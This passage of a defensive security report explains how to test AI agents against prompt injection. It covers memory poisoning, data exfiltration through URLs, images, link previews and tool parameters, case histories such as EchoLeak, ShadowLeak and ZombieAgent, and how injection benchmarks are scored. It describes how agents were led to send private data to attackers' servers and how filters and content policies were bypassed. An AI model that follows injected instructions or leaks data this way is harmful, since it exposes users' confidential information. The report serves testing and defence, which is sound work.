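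If the software records which memories were in the context window each time it saves a new one, an investigator can list every entry that might contain a copy of the poisoned memory. Neither this method nor restoring Monday's backup recovers the invoice. Restoring the backup is simpler, but it also deletes the week's legitimate notes, and the company has to know that the attack began on Tuesday.

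### A test in two sessions

The earlier invoice tests end with the session, so they would miss a note that causes no harm until Friday. The tester needs one session to plant the false address and a later one to see whether it has any effect.

| Field | Entry for the two-session test |
|---|---|
| Attacker's access | Can open tickets as a contact of the haulage firm; has no access to the agent's memory |
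| Entry point | An attachment that gives a false billing address, controlled by the tester, as an ordinary fact |
| Boundary at stake | The line between Tuesday's session and later ones |
| Forbidden outcomes | Memory presents the false address as a fact; in a later session, the system sends an email to that address |
| Check | Compare memory before and after the first session; compare the recipients in the mail server's log with the verified contact |

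The tester saves a copy of the memory, submits the ticket and waits until the session has ended and any background summarising has finished. The tester then searches the memory for the exact address and also reads the new entries, because the model may have reworded the claim. An entry saying that an unverified ticket asked for a change of address shouldn't count as a failure.

In the second session, the manager asks for a different invoice without mentioning the ticket. If the agent reopens Tuesday's attachment, which the log of tool calls will show, the tester is measuring an ordinary indirect injection. The log should also show which memories the software retrieved, to help explain a good result. If the email goes to the right person, the search may have missed the note, or the agent may have preferred the customer record. If the search missed it, a slightly different request on Monday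 could still send an invoice to the wrong address.

If the agent doesn't save the false address, the tester can add it to memory by hand and run the second session. This shows whether the later defences work when the first one fails. But it assumes a much stronger attacker, so the result needs its own line in the report.

The memory should contain a realistic set of notes about the haulage firm, including some about its invoices. The tester also needs a control run with a clean attachment and several later sessions, since the effect may appear in only a few tasks. Between runs, the tester restores the saved copy of the memory so that one attack doesn't affect the next.

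Finally, after a run in which the false address reached memory, the tester asks the company to remove the address using its normal procedure. The manager then requests another invoice in a new session. If the email still goes to the false address, the company missed a copy.

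## Data exfiltration through links, images and tool parameters

An exfiltration channel is a route by which data the agent can read reaches someone not entitled to it. One such channel is email, which carried the misdirected invoices in the earlier tests, so the mail server has a record of who received them. Another is the address of a web request, which can contain private data even if the agent's reply contains nothing sensitive.

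### What a web address can carry

The part of a web address after the site's name can contain almost any text. When someone searches an online shop, for example, the search term often becomes part of the address. The browser sends this text to the site's server, which usually logs it.

OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) describes how an attacker can steal data through a URL. The attacker uses a web page or email to get the model to request a URL on the attacker's site with private data added to the end, then reads the data in the site's log. The attack works whatever the site sends back, so the agent can still give the user an accurate and harmless answer.

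*Silent Egress* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) measured how often a check on the agent's final answer would miss such a leak. The user always asked for a summary, and the agent automatically read a preview of any page the user mentioned. The researchers put hostile instructions in parts of the page such as its title or description. In about 89% of 480 runs, the agent sent private data to the researchers' server. Checks on the final answer missed 95% of these leaks.

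The 89% figure is a poor guide to current products because the agent used a small open model with almost no standing instructions and had the private data in its context window from the start. The 95% figure is more likely to apply elsewhere because it depends mainly on what the check inspects.

### Who sends the request

The routes differ in what sends the data, and this determines whether the user can stop a leak and whose logs would show it.

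| Route | What sends the data | What the user has to do | Who could have a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link in a reply | The user's browser | Click | The user's company |
| Image in a reply | The chat interface | Nothing | The user's company |
| Link preview | The messaging app, often from its own servers | Nothing | The messaging company |
| Page the agent opens | The agent's browsing tool | Nothing, unless the tool asks for approval | Whoever runs the tool |
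| Tool parameter | The tool call | Nothing, unless the tool asks for approval | Whoever runs the agent or the tool |
| Email or public post | The mail server or website | Nothing, unless the tool asks for approval | The user's company and the website |

Images need no click because many chat interfaces display Markdown, a simple formatting language in which a reply can include a picture by giving its address. The interface requests the picture as soon as the reply appears. (The instruction isn't hidden in the picture here, as it was in some of the earlier attacks. The leak is in the request for it.)

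Messaging apps create a similar problem when they fetch a page to show its title and a thumbnail. Willison (2024) describes the risk in Slack, where a chatbot with access to private data could leak it just by posting a link. PromptArmor's *Data Exfil from Agents in Messaging Apps* reports that OpenClaw was exposed to this risk by default in Telegram. (PromptArmor is a security company that shares its name with the injection detector in the memory tests.) In both apps, a developer can turn off previews for the agent's messages.

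An agent that can open web pages can leak data in the URLs it requests, without putting a link in its reply. *Takedown* (2025), a study of coding agents, found one that could fetch pages without approval. The agent's context included the contents of the user's open files by default, and other flaws let an attacker reach more files. In *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration* (2025), a manipulated blog post led an agent to look up confidential company information and send it out through its web search tool. Calling a tool on someone else's server sends any private data in the parameters outside the company.

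An agent can also leak data through ordinary outputs such as email and public posts, without a specially built address. For example, anything it writes in a comment on a public code repository is published. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode*, a help page about a restrictive ChatGPT setting, recommends that administrators not enable actions that change something, even in a trusted app, unless they can confirm that an attacker won't see the effect.

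The support agent has no tool for opening web pages, but it still has several of these channels. Its interface might load images in a draft, or the account manager might use the agent through a messaging app that previews links. The simplest channel is the reply to the ticket. If the attacker is the haulage firm's own contact, the agent can leak a competitor's prices in a reply sent to the correct address. Checking for altered recipients or inspecting web addresses would not stop this leak.

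### The first image leaks

In April 2023, Roman Samoilenko showed that images in ChatGPT's replies could leak a user's chat data (Willison, 2023). His attack required the victim to paste copied text that contained hidden instructions. The same month, Johann Rehberger, who writes the blog Embrace The Red, reported image leaks to OpenAI and to Microsoft, whose Bing Chat had the same weakness. An attacker could plant the instructions in a comment or an advertisement on the page the user was viewing, according to Embrace The Red's *Bing Chat*.

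Microsoft told Rehberger on 15 June 2023 that it had fixed the problem. The fix included a content security policy, which is a website's list of the places from which the browser may load content. Bing Chat could then load images from only a few Microsoft domains.

OpenAI began to address the problem in December 2023 by having the ChatGPT website use an OpenAI server to check whether an image's address was safe before displaying the image. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that the check rejected an obvious leak but accepted some addresses on Rehberger's test site while rejecting others that were nearly identical, and Rehberger couldn't tell why. The iPhone app didn't have the check because OpenAI had put it in the website's code and had to add it to each app separately.

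Google's Gemini doesn't display external images, according to a Google statement quoted by the security company Checkmarx. Checkmarx also demonstrated a data leak through images in Microsoft's Copilot Chat. It says Microsoft didn't consider the leak a vulnerability and so made no commitment to fix it.

### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the security company Aim Security found in January 2025, let an attacker get past several defences by sending one email to an employee. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could retrieve the email along with internal files. Its answer then included an image address containing confidential data, and the interface sent that data out when it requested the image.

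*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) explains how each of Copilot's defences failed. A classifier meant to detect prompt injections missed the attacker's email, which read like a request to its human recipient. A filter removed outside links from Copilot's answers but missed a less common way of writing them. A content security policy stopped the browser from contacting unapproved sites but allowed a Microsoft Teams service that fetched content from other addresses on request. The browser sent the data to this service, which passed it on to the attacker's site.

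Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025 and published an advisory on 11 June. The company said there was no evidence that anyone had used the attack against customers. Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first real-world attack of its kind on a production system. That depends on what counts as such an attack, since Rehberger's server received conversation data from the live ChatGPT in 2023, with the affected user's consent.

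New cases keep appearing. Willison keeps a list of exfiltration attacks, which had 41 posts when he added a demonstration against Google's Antigravity coding tool. In it, a hostile web page led the model to collect credentials and code from the user's workspace and send them out.

### ShadowLeak and ZombieAgent in ChatGPT

Restricting images doesn't prevent exfiltration when the agent opens a page itself. *ShadowLeak*, by the security company Radware, describes an attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that reads sources to write a report. A user connected it to Gmail and asked it to go through the day's messages. Hidden instructions in one message led the agent to send a name and address from another email to Radware's test server.

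The request came from OpenAI's servers, so the user's company couldn't have seen it in its network logs or blocked it in the browser. At the time, ChatGPT restricted which addresses it could display images from, but Radware found no comparable restriction on the pages the agent could open.

Direct instructions to send the data failed, but after several attempts, a message disguised as routine personnel business worked. Radware reports a 100% success rate for its final version. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) quotes from the email that Radware published and gives a success rate of 50% in testing. Neither company says how many trials its rate is based on. Radware had several versions of the email, so the two rates may describe different tests. Even a 50% rate would be serious, because each attempt takes only one email.

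Radware reported ShadowLeak on 18 June 2025, and OpenAI fixed it in early August. After the fix, ChatGPT could open URLs only exactly as it had received them, which should have prevented it from adding private data to them.

An agent can also leak data through its choice of which URLs to open. In Radware's *ZombieAgent*, the attacker supplied many complete URLs, and ChatGPT leaked data through the ones it opened. This didn't break the rule against changing URLs, because ChatGPT opened them exactly as supplied.

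ZombieAgent could also persist through memory. OpenAI had prevented ChatGPT from using its memory after reading from a connected service in the same chat, but ChatGPT could still use its memory first and then read from the service. A file the user shared once could plant an instruction in memory that made ChatGPT read the attacker's email in later chats.

Radware reported this attack on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed it on 16 December. After the fix, ChatGPT would open a link from an email only if the link was in a public index or the user had provided it, according to *ChatGPT falls to new data-pilfering attack*, a press report from January 2026.

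### OpenAI's rule for public addresses

On 28 January 2026, OpenAI explained the general rule it now uses to decide whether an agent may load an address automatically. An OpenAI crawler, which explores the web as a search engine does, records the public addresses it finds and has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before an agent loads a page or an image, the software looks for that exact address in the crawler's index.

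If the address is there, the agent can load it without asking. If it isn't, the software either prompts the agent to try another site or warns the user that the address is unverified and may contain information from the conversation. The warning includes the address so the user can inspect it.

The rule works because the crawler has no access to private conversations. Suppose an agent wants to check a courier's opening hours. The courier's public page is probably in the index, so it loads. If a hostile message gets the agent to add the haulage firm's credit limit to the page's address, the new address is almost certainly not in the index.

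OpenAI considered a simpler rule that would allow only well-known sites, but found two problems with it. Many trusted sites have redirects, which can send a request from an approved site to the attacker's. A strict list would also block many harmless pages, and people who see frequent false alarms can learn to approve warnings without reading them. EchoLeak showed that an approved service may also fetch other addresses itself. A trusted site may also publish what its users write, as a public code repository does.

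OpenAI says the rule aims to prevent an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the URL itself. It doesn't guarantee that a page is accurate or free of harmful instructions, or that the site won't try to deceive the user. A page can pass the check and still contain an injection that makes the agent email a file to a stranger.

In March 2026, OpenAI described a broader safeguard called Safe Url, which tries to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transmission. Safe Url covers page visits and bookmarks in OpenAI's Atlas browser, as well as searches and page visits in Deep Research. A search query can contain private data even when every address the agent opens is public.

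### Weaknesses that remain

The method behind ZombieAgent can still leak small amounts of data through addresses in a public index. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* reports that OpenAI acknowledges this weakness in its technical paper. Rehberger suggests storing each page for a few minutes or refusing to visit the same address twice in a session, either of which would limit the leak but not eliminate it.

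Some parts of a product may also lack the check. Rehberger found that ChatGPT's macOS app, like its iPhone app, had lacked OpenAI's earlier protection. Developers who add a new feature may not know that the check exists. Some data travels by routes other than web addresses, such as the shared internal service that Check Point Research found connecting ChatGPT accounts.

Anthropic's similar rule for Claude's page-fetching tool had an exception for links on pages the tool had already fetched. Ayush Paul found this gap and built a site that led Claude through a series of such links. The path Claude took revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Willison (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the exception in July 2026. Anthropic paid no reward, saying it had already found the problem internally.

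For people who need stronger protection, OpenAI introduced Lockdown Mode for its enterprise plans in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), ChatGPT in this mode can browse only stored copies of pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. Users also lose Deep Research and agent mode, and replies may not display images.

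OpenAI still doesn't guarantee that data can't leave, particularly through apps that an administrator has enabled. The setting also doesn't affect network access in Codex. Willison (2026) approves of the design because its limits don't depend on a model's judgment, but concludes that ChatGPT's default settings must lack robust protection against a determined attacker. That conclusion seems fair, though OpenAI says that most users don't need the extra protection.

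### Tools that steal data in their own code

All of these attacks use hostile text to mislead a model. Once an agent has called a malicious tool, however, the tool's own code can take the data without misleading the model. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) lists 13 kinds of harmful behaviour in such tools, including three kinds of exfiltration.

In remote exfiltration, a malicious tool sends the user's request and the record of the agent's earlier steps to the attacker's server, which it can do only if the agent passes them to it as parameters. In local exfiltration, the tool saves them in a file on the user's computer for later collection. In file-to-remote exfiltration, the tool reads files already on the computer, such as the agent's memory or stored passwords, and sends their contents to the attacker.

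Each kind of theft calls for a different limit. If the agent gives a currency converter only an amount and two currencies, the tool can't send or save the rest of the conversation. But a tool installed on the user's computer normally inherits the agent's file access, so it may still be able to read the agent's files unless a sandbox hides them. Blocking the tool's network access stops both kinds of remote theft, but the tool can still save data to a local file that another program later sends.

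Reviewing a tool's code before installation offers limited protection. Hu and colleagues built 1,300 malicious tools and hid malicious code in another 5,727 real ones. Existing scanners, including some designed for agent tools, missed many of them and flagged many harmless tools. When a tool runs on a remote server, the user may have no code to review.

### Comparing the repairs

The table compares five repairs by the routes they cover and what they cost the user.

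| Repair | Routes covered | Main gap | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content security policy | Images and other content the browser loads | Clicks, previews and requests from the agent's own tools | Many outside images don't appear |
| Address check | Images and pages, wherever the product uses the check | Small leaks through public addresses; email and other tools | Warnings for new or private pages |
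| Proxy | All traffic the company sends through it | Requests from an AI provider's or messaging company's servers | Delays, and some blocked sites |
| Limits on tool parameters | Pages and searches the agent requests | Fields that need free text | The agent can reach fewer pages |
| User warning | Any action the software can pause | People who approve without reading | Interruptions |

A content security policy disrupts little work because most tasks don't depend on outside images. If the haulage firm sends a photograph of a damaged pallet, the support software can store a copy and display that. The policy mostly fails when the list of permitted sites is too broad, as EchoLeak showed.

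A company can route its outgoing requests through a proxy, a server that can check the whole address, follow redirects and block the final destination. Lan and colleagues found that network controls such as lists of allowed domains and redirect checks worked considerably better than instructions in the prompt. Reddy and Gujral also suggest a proxy that loads only images whose addresses the company's software has signed, using signatures that expire after a set time. They expect this to stop attacks like EchoLeak, but they didn't test it. The Teams service in that attack was itself a kind of proxy, so a proxy that fetches any address can increase the risk.

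According to Anthropic's *Web fetch tool* documentation, developers can restrict the tool to certain domains and cap the number of requests, and the tool rejects URLs longer than 250 characters. The documentation warns that letters from other alphabets can make a hostile domain look like an approved one. Before the July repair, it also listed URLs from other tools' results as acceptable. A link in a support ticket could therefore have been accepted if the support agent had this tool, because the agent receives tickets as tool results. Anthropic advises against using the tool where an agent handles both untrusted input and sensitive data, as the support agent does in most of its work.

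A cap on requests limits a leak even when the attacker uses only permitted addresses. One choice among N addresses conveys at most log₂ N bits. With 1,024 addresses, that is 10 bits per request, so five requests can convey up to 50 bits, which is enough for a phone number but far too little for a customer's correspondence. A five-request cap may be acceptable for a company that only needs to protect long documents, but it should not be for one that handles short access codes.

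Warnings cover the most routes, because software can pause almost any action, but they rely on the user. PromptArmor recommends asking the user before loading an outside image and showing the image's full address. The address helps if the private data in it is readable, but much less if the attacker has disguised the data. Showing the information that would be sent, as Safe Url does, helps the user judge the request. The company should block unnecessary routes to keep warnings rare.

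Instructions to the model are the easiest defence to add, but they are fragile. *The Framing Gap* (2026) tested confidentiality rules in an agent's instructions. A rule against disclosing the secret in any form reduced leaks from 31.9% to zero. A rule that listed specific forbidden behaviours without this general clause allowed leaks in 48.8% of cases. A company could easily write the second rule because it seems more careful.

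### Confirming a leak with dummy data

To confirm these leaks without risking real information, a tester can use unique dummy values, as in the first invoice test, this time in a fictional customer's records. A value might look like an access key, but it shouldn't open anything. Each record needs its own value in each run so that the tester can tell which record leaked and when. The tester also sets up a web server used only to log every request it receives.

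Testers can first check, without staging an attack, whether the interface loads links or images automatically. They put a harmless link or image from a test server into a message, display it where the agent's replies normally appear, and watch the server's log. If a request arrives without a click, the interface can leak data whenever the model writes an address that contains private data and points to an attacker's server. PromptArmor offers a public page for testing link previews this way. Testers should send it only dummy values, since PromptArmor collects the logs.

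The second test includes the model. The tester uses a ticket attachment to try to get the dummy value sent to the test server, and also runs the same ticket with a clean attachment. If the first test found an open channel, the company should close it even if this model doesn't send the value, because the next one might. *The Framing Gap* found that the ChatGPT product leaked in none of 48 valid trials, while the model leaked in up to 100% of trials when the researchers used it directly through OpenAI's developer interface. They couldn't tell which part of the product made the difference. Zero leaks in 48 trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as about 6%.

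A request containing the dummy value confirms the leak. A request without it is still worth reporting, because it shows that hostile text can make the system contact an outside server. Radware saw such requests while developing ShadowLeak, before it got them to include the data.

A search for the exact value misses data that the agent has encoded or split up, just as it misses reworded data. Lan and colleagues found that splitting data across several requests reduced the leak visible in any one of them by 73%. The tester should therefore read all the requests from a run together, which is manageable on a server that nobody else has a reason to visit.

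The receiving server's log is more useful than the company's own network log, which wouldn't have shown ShadowLeak. The server's log often also identifies the program that made the request, such as Slack's preview service, which helps the tester find the route. For the other routes, the tester searches outgoing email and a test repository for the dummy value, and compares the computer's files before and after the run to find anything a tool saved.

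The tester should keep the server running after the session ends, since someone may open a link or image in a reply later. The tester should also repeat the test in every app that employees use, since protections can differ between apps, as they did between ChatGPT's website and its iPhone app.

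## How the tests are scored and what the results show

An attack success rate of 5% can mean that one attempt in 20 worked, or that repeated attempts eventually worked in one situation in 20. It can also mean that the agent requested a forbidden action 5% of the time and other software stopped it every time. Before comparing two rates, a reader needs to know what counted as a success in each test and what the number of successes was divided by.

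### What counts as a success

Suppose the attachment to the haulage firm's ticket leads the support agent to write an email containing a competitor's prices, but the mail server is down, so the email is never sent. Published tests would give this run different scores.

*NetInjectBench* (2026) tests agents that manage computer networks. Its mock tools record a call without changing anything, so it scores the agent's choice of tool. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) counts an attack as successful when the attacker's chosen text appears in an argument of an action the agent requests. Rules like these would count the unsent email. *AgentSafeEvo* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge that marks a run unsafe once the agent plans to follow a harmful hostile instruction, even if the action later fails.

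*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead checks the state of a simulated environment, for example whether an unauthorised payment went through. That kind of check would find no delivered email. The competition in Gray Swan's *your ai agent can be compromised youd never know* had a stricter rule, which required the attacker to cause the harmful action and hide it from the user.

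None of these rules measures harm. If the email had gone out with prices that the competitor publishes on its own website, it would have counted as a leak without harming anyone.

A tester can avoid choosing a single scoring rule by recording how far each attack got. In *Kill-Chain Canaries*, Wang (2026) put a unique marker in hostile text and followed it through 950 runs with five models. The four stages were the agent receiving the text, storing it, passing it on, and carrying out its instruction. Every model received the text every time, so all the differences in safety came from the later stages.

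The choice of denominator can change the result even more. If a tester makes 100 attempts in each of 50 scenarios and 50 attempts succeed, the rate per attempt is 1%. The rate per scenario is 100% if each scenario had one success, but 2% if all the successes came in one scenario. A count of vulnerable systems would include this system in both cases, because at least one attempt succeeded.

### Programs and models as judges

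*AutoPI* (2026) describes how agent tests are usually scored. A program checks the state of the environment or the agent's tool calls to determine whether the attacker's goal was met. Some benchmarks also use a model to judge what a program can't check.

A scoring program gives the same verdict every time, but it finds only what its author thought to look for. Using a model as the judge makes it possible to recognise a leak that the agent has reworded, but models make mistakes, and the transcript they judge contains the attacker's text. Wang and colleagues told the judge in AgentSafeEvo to treat everything in the transcript as evidence and never as instructions, but agents often get similar warnings and don't always follow them.

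*INFUSE* (2026) scored attacks against 19 models with both a model judge and a rule-based check. The judge marked 19.6% of the attacked runs as compromised, while the rule-based check marked 15.4%. The judge may have caught disguised successes that the rules missed, or it may have marked harmless runs as compromised. To find out, someone would have to read the runs on which the two methods disagreed.

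Human reviewers sometimes disagree too. In *Agent-Fence*, Puppala, Hossain and colleagues had two reviewers label ambiguous cases independently. On a 20% sample, their agreement was 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance.

Judging only the agent's written reply can produce a wrong score even if the judge reads the reply correctly. Chen and colleagues found that agents built with OpenAI's and Google's software kits often carried out a harmful action and then refused to do it. They suggest this happens because the agents request several tool calls in one batch without considering the consequences of each. A judge that saw only the reply would count the refusal as a success for the defence.

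### What automated prompting leaves untested

This limitation affects PyRIT, a free Microsoft toolkit for automated red-teaming. PyRIT sends a model many attack prompts, revises them over several turns and scores the replies. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* (June 2026) compared PyRIT with the requirements in the Alliance's own guide.

The evaluation found PyRIT strong at long adversarial conversations, disguising prompts through encoding or translation, and keeping records. But it can't observe real tool calls or track an agent's state, and it tests only one target at a time. Any roles, permissions or memories in its tests are simulated. A tester can tell the model that it has been promoted to administrator and see how it replies, but this doesn't show whether the server behind the model would accept an administrator's request.

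PyRIT can therefore test encoded inputs much better than the other attacks on the support agent. It can show how a model responds to a false memory, but not whether an agent saved one. By itself, it also can't show whether a record crossed a tenant boundary or whether the chat interface loaded an image from an attacker's server. A test of written replies would not have revealed the missing access check in the shared-memory service MemClaw either.

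The Cloud Security Alliance puts PyRIT's coverage at over 95% for core red-teaming, 80% for testing an agent's responses to prompts and 40% for checking the whole system. These figures look more like expert estimates than measurements, but their ranking is plausible. Test results depend on the models that write the attacks and score the replies. Many models refuse to write attack prompts, and the others vary in quality, so a test that finds no failures may only mean that the attacking model was weak.

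These are mostly reasons to add other checks. A company could use PyRIT to write the hostile tickets, then examine the mail log, the record lookups and the agent's memory.

### Security and ordinary work

Most good tests report how much legitimate work the agent completes as well as how often attacks succeed, because a support agent that refused every ticket would never leak anything.

Wang and colleagues tested a filter called Prompt Guard 2 on a small open model, Qwen3-8B. When the filter flags a tool's output as a suspected injection, it replaces the entire output with a notice, which removes both the injected instruction and any information the agent needs for the user's task. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the filter lowered the attack success rate from 22.2% to 16.4%, but the share of user tasks completed under attack also fell, from 53.6% to 47.4%.

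Security doesn't always reduce usefulness. After Wang and colleagues trained the same model against an attacker that improved along with it, attacks succeeded 6.2% of the time and the model completed 66.5% of its tasks under attack.

Tests should measure how well an agent does its ordinary tasks, both with and without attacks. The score without attacks shows how much a defence reduces the agent's usefulness, and the score under attack shows whether an attacker can stop the agent from working. Some benchmarks combine security and usefulness in one score, but a middling score could belong to a safe agent that completes few tasks or a productive one that leaks data.

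Small samples also make these figures less precise. *DefenseComposer* (2026) uses 40 runs without attacks, so one different outcome changes the completion rate by 2.5 percentage points.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A low success rate per attempt can still be a serious risk if the attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has the same chance p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

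P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 300 attempts, it rises to about 95%. A hostile contact at the haulage firm could plausibly open 100 tickets over a few months.

The same calculation shows how much a clean test result proves. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no successes in 300 attempts is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A tester who sees none can therefore say, at 95% confidence, that the rate is no higher than about 1%. For any clean result, this upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of attempts, so showing that the rate is no higher than 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean attempts.

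For 40 clean runs, this approximation gives 7.5%, while *DefenseComposer* gives 8.8% because it uses the Wilson interval, which is a little more cautious here.

### Why attempts aren't independent

Running the same attachment 300 times mostly measures how often that particular attachment succeeds. *The Framing Gap*, the study of confidentiality rules, found that success rates for individual wordings ranged from 0% to 100%, with a mean of 52%. That mean depends on which wordings the researchers chose. An attacker who tried three wordings of one known method succeeded about 96% of the time.

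A large collection of successful attacks can also contain many near-copies. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reports on an experiment in which one automated attack tool, PISmith, found 7,132 working attacks and another, RL-Hammer, found 4,282. The researchers trained copies of the same small model on each collection and tested them with new attacks. At worst, attackers hijacked the copy trained on PISmith's attacks in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 of 40 for the copy trained on RL-Hammer's.

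The researchers think both tools kept reusing the same few techniques in different words. The test was small and used tasks already known to be vulnerable, but the larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups. A vendor that reports withstanding thousands of attacks should therefore say how many different techniques those attacks used.

Attempts are also not independent when an attacker learns from failures, because each attempt can be better than the last. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested this on seven browser agents with 1,024 tasks. It started with a fixed injection for each task and allowed up to 64 attempts, stopping at the first success. The table shows the results for four of the agents, alongside the formula's prediction if all 64 attempts were independent and as likely to succeed as the original injection.

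| Model | Original injection | Predicted over 64 independent attempts | Measured with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 73% | 30.66% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 27% | 65.23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 32% | 78.81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 85% | 92.87% |

The formula predicts too few successes for three of the models, probably because the attacker improved, and far too many for Sonnet 5. The overestimate could happen if the few tasks where the original injection worked were unusually easy and many others resisted every version. GPT-5.5 also looks safer than Sonnet 5 under the original injections but less safe under the adapted attacks.

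Attackers broke 284 of the 1,024 tasks on all seven agents, so some situations seem to be dangerous whichever model a company chooses.

*AutoPI* recommends testing with an attacker who tries as hard as possible and stating how many attempts the attacker was allowed for each result. It reports the share of scenarios broken at each number of attempts. NIST, the US standards agency, also concluded from its own experiments that tests of agent hijacking need to be adaptive and that shared test frameworks need continual updates. A fixed test is still useful for checking that a software update hasn't brought back an old weakness.

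### How the mix of tests changes an average

Wang and colleagues built 10,310 adversarial tasks for AgentSafeEvo, divided into six types and 13 subtypes. They used the tasks to train attackers, but the arithmetic would be the same for a test set of that size.

Suppose an agent fails 60% of the misinformation tasks, which give it false claims but no instructions, and 10% of the others. The same agent's average failure rate would be 15% if 1,031 of the 10,310 tasks were misinformation tasks, and 35% if 5,155 were.

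The types in a collection may also differ from the ones a company needs. In AgentSafeEvo, manipulated tool arguments fall partly under direct prompt injection and partly under misinformation. Two of the six types involve a harmful request from the user, which matters little for a support agent whose only user is the account manager. Memory poisoning and tenant boundaries have no types of their own.

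*BrowseSafe++* shows the same effect in real results. Against Sonnet 5, attacks that tried only to change the agent's answer succeeded in 40.57% of tasks, while attacks that tried to change something in an application succeeded in 7.90%. The overall rate of 30.66% implies that about 70% of the tasks were of the first kind. If the proportions had been reversed, the overall rate for the same agent would have been about 18%.

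Scores can vary even more between benchmarks. Wang and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B before any safety training and found attack success rates of 22.2% on AgentDojo, 49.1% on Agent-SafetyBench and 60.4% on MCP Security Bench. The model was the same each time, so the spread reflects differences between the tests. Scores from different benchmarks therefore can't be used to rank two products.

### AgentDojo and the public competitions

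AgentDojo, published in 2024, has been the most common test in research on tool arguments and data-flow rules. It has 97 user tasks and 629 security cases, set in a workplace, Slack, travel booking and banking. Each security case pairs a user task with an attack hidden in a tool's output. The benchmark measures how many attacks succeed and how many user tasks the agent completes.

Wang and colleagues describe AgentDojo's environments as dynamic and stateful, while Chen and colleagues call it static because it only adds malicious instructions to fixed tool outputs. Both descriptions are partly fair, because the agent's actions change the simulated accounts but the attacker doesn't respond to them. Several defences now stop every standard attack in AgentDojo, so a score of zero is weak evidence that a defence would stop a determined attacker. For example, Zorz reports that off-the-shelf AgentDojo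 attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time on average against agents trained with PIPETTE, a newer method. However, attackers who revised their injections about 250 times succeeded in up to 10% of a set of 40 difficult cases.

Public competitions test agents against attackers who adapt. Andy Zou and colleagues describe a 2025 competition in which participants made 1.8 million attempts against 22 agents, and over 60,000 of them (about 3%) succeeded. A later competition by Gray Swan, a security company, focused on indirect injection and covered 13 models and 41 scenarios. Its 464 participants made more than 272,000 attempts and succeeded at least once against every model.

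Attack success rates for individual models in such competitions are hard to interpret because people may make more attempts on a model that seems difficult or carries a better prize, and beginners' failures count as much as experts'. The finding that every model was broken by at least one participant is more reliable, although it doesn't show how much effort each successful attack took.

### DTap and Agent-Fence

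DTap simulates more than 50 services, including Gmail, Slack, PayPal and Salesforce. Its benchmark has 6,682 tasks, of which 3,876 are attacks and the rest measure ordinary work. Chen and colleagues report that 17 specialists spent more than 16,000 hours on the platform and benchmark over 20 months, and that model fees came to $120,000.

The tests separated indirect attacks, in which an outsider plants hostile content, from direct attacks, in which the user is the attacker. Agents built with Google's kit failed most often against indirect attacks, in 55.7% of cases. OpenClaw running DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed most often against direct attacks, in 59.6% of cases. The most resistant agent, Claude Code, failed in about a quarter of cases.

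These rates are probably higher than typical attacks would achieve, because an automated attacker refined each attack against a stand-in agent and people then reviewed it. But the attacks weren't refined separately for each agent in the comparison, so someone targeting one product might succeed more often. Tested models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 are also no longer the newest.

The results by attack type are more useful for planning tests. Attacks succeeded more often when the hostile text was in tools and skills (reusable procedures) than when it was in ordinary content such as emails. Agents were weaker against data exfiltration and privilege escalation than against requests for harmful writing. They were also easier to attack through email, messaging and calendars than through payment or shopping services. A support agent that reads tickets and sends email therefore does some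 of the work on which agents failed most often.

DTap compares complete products, so its results combine the effects of the model and the software around it. Puppala and colleagues tried to isolate the software's effect by using the same model, Qwen2.5-32B, in eight agent designs. They gave the agents 91 research questions and applied 14 classes of attack gradually over long conversations. A security break could be an unauthorised tool call, an unsafe argument, an action for the wrong person, a corrupted goal or memory, or a wrong answer caused by the attack.

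The average break rate ranged from 29% for LangGraph to 51% for AutoGPT. Among the classes of attack, those that run up the owner's costs succeeded most often, at 62%. Attacks that confused the agent about who had authority succeeded 54% of the time, and poisoned search material 47%. In two of the designs, turning off persistent memory reduced breaks from poisoned material and manipulated plans by up to 35%.

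The results by class need some caution because they appear to conflict. *Agent-Fence* labels all eight designs as exposed to direct prompt injection, which under its rules requires breaks in at least 30% of runs, but it also reports rates below 20% for attacks through prompts. The comparison between designs is probably more reliable, since Puppala and colleagues found a similar pattern with a second model. However, the tasks were factual questions and involved no customers or tenants.

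*Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026) presents an adaptive method, from a study of 14 models, that isolates one variable at a time. The method would have helped in the test of split-up instructions, which couldn't separate the effect of splitting from the effect of the added filler.

### Figures for recent models

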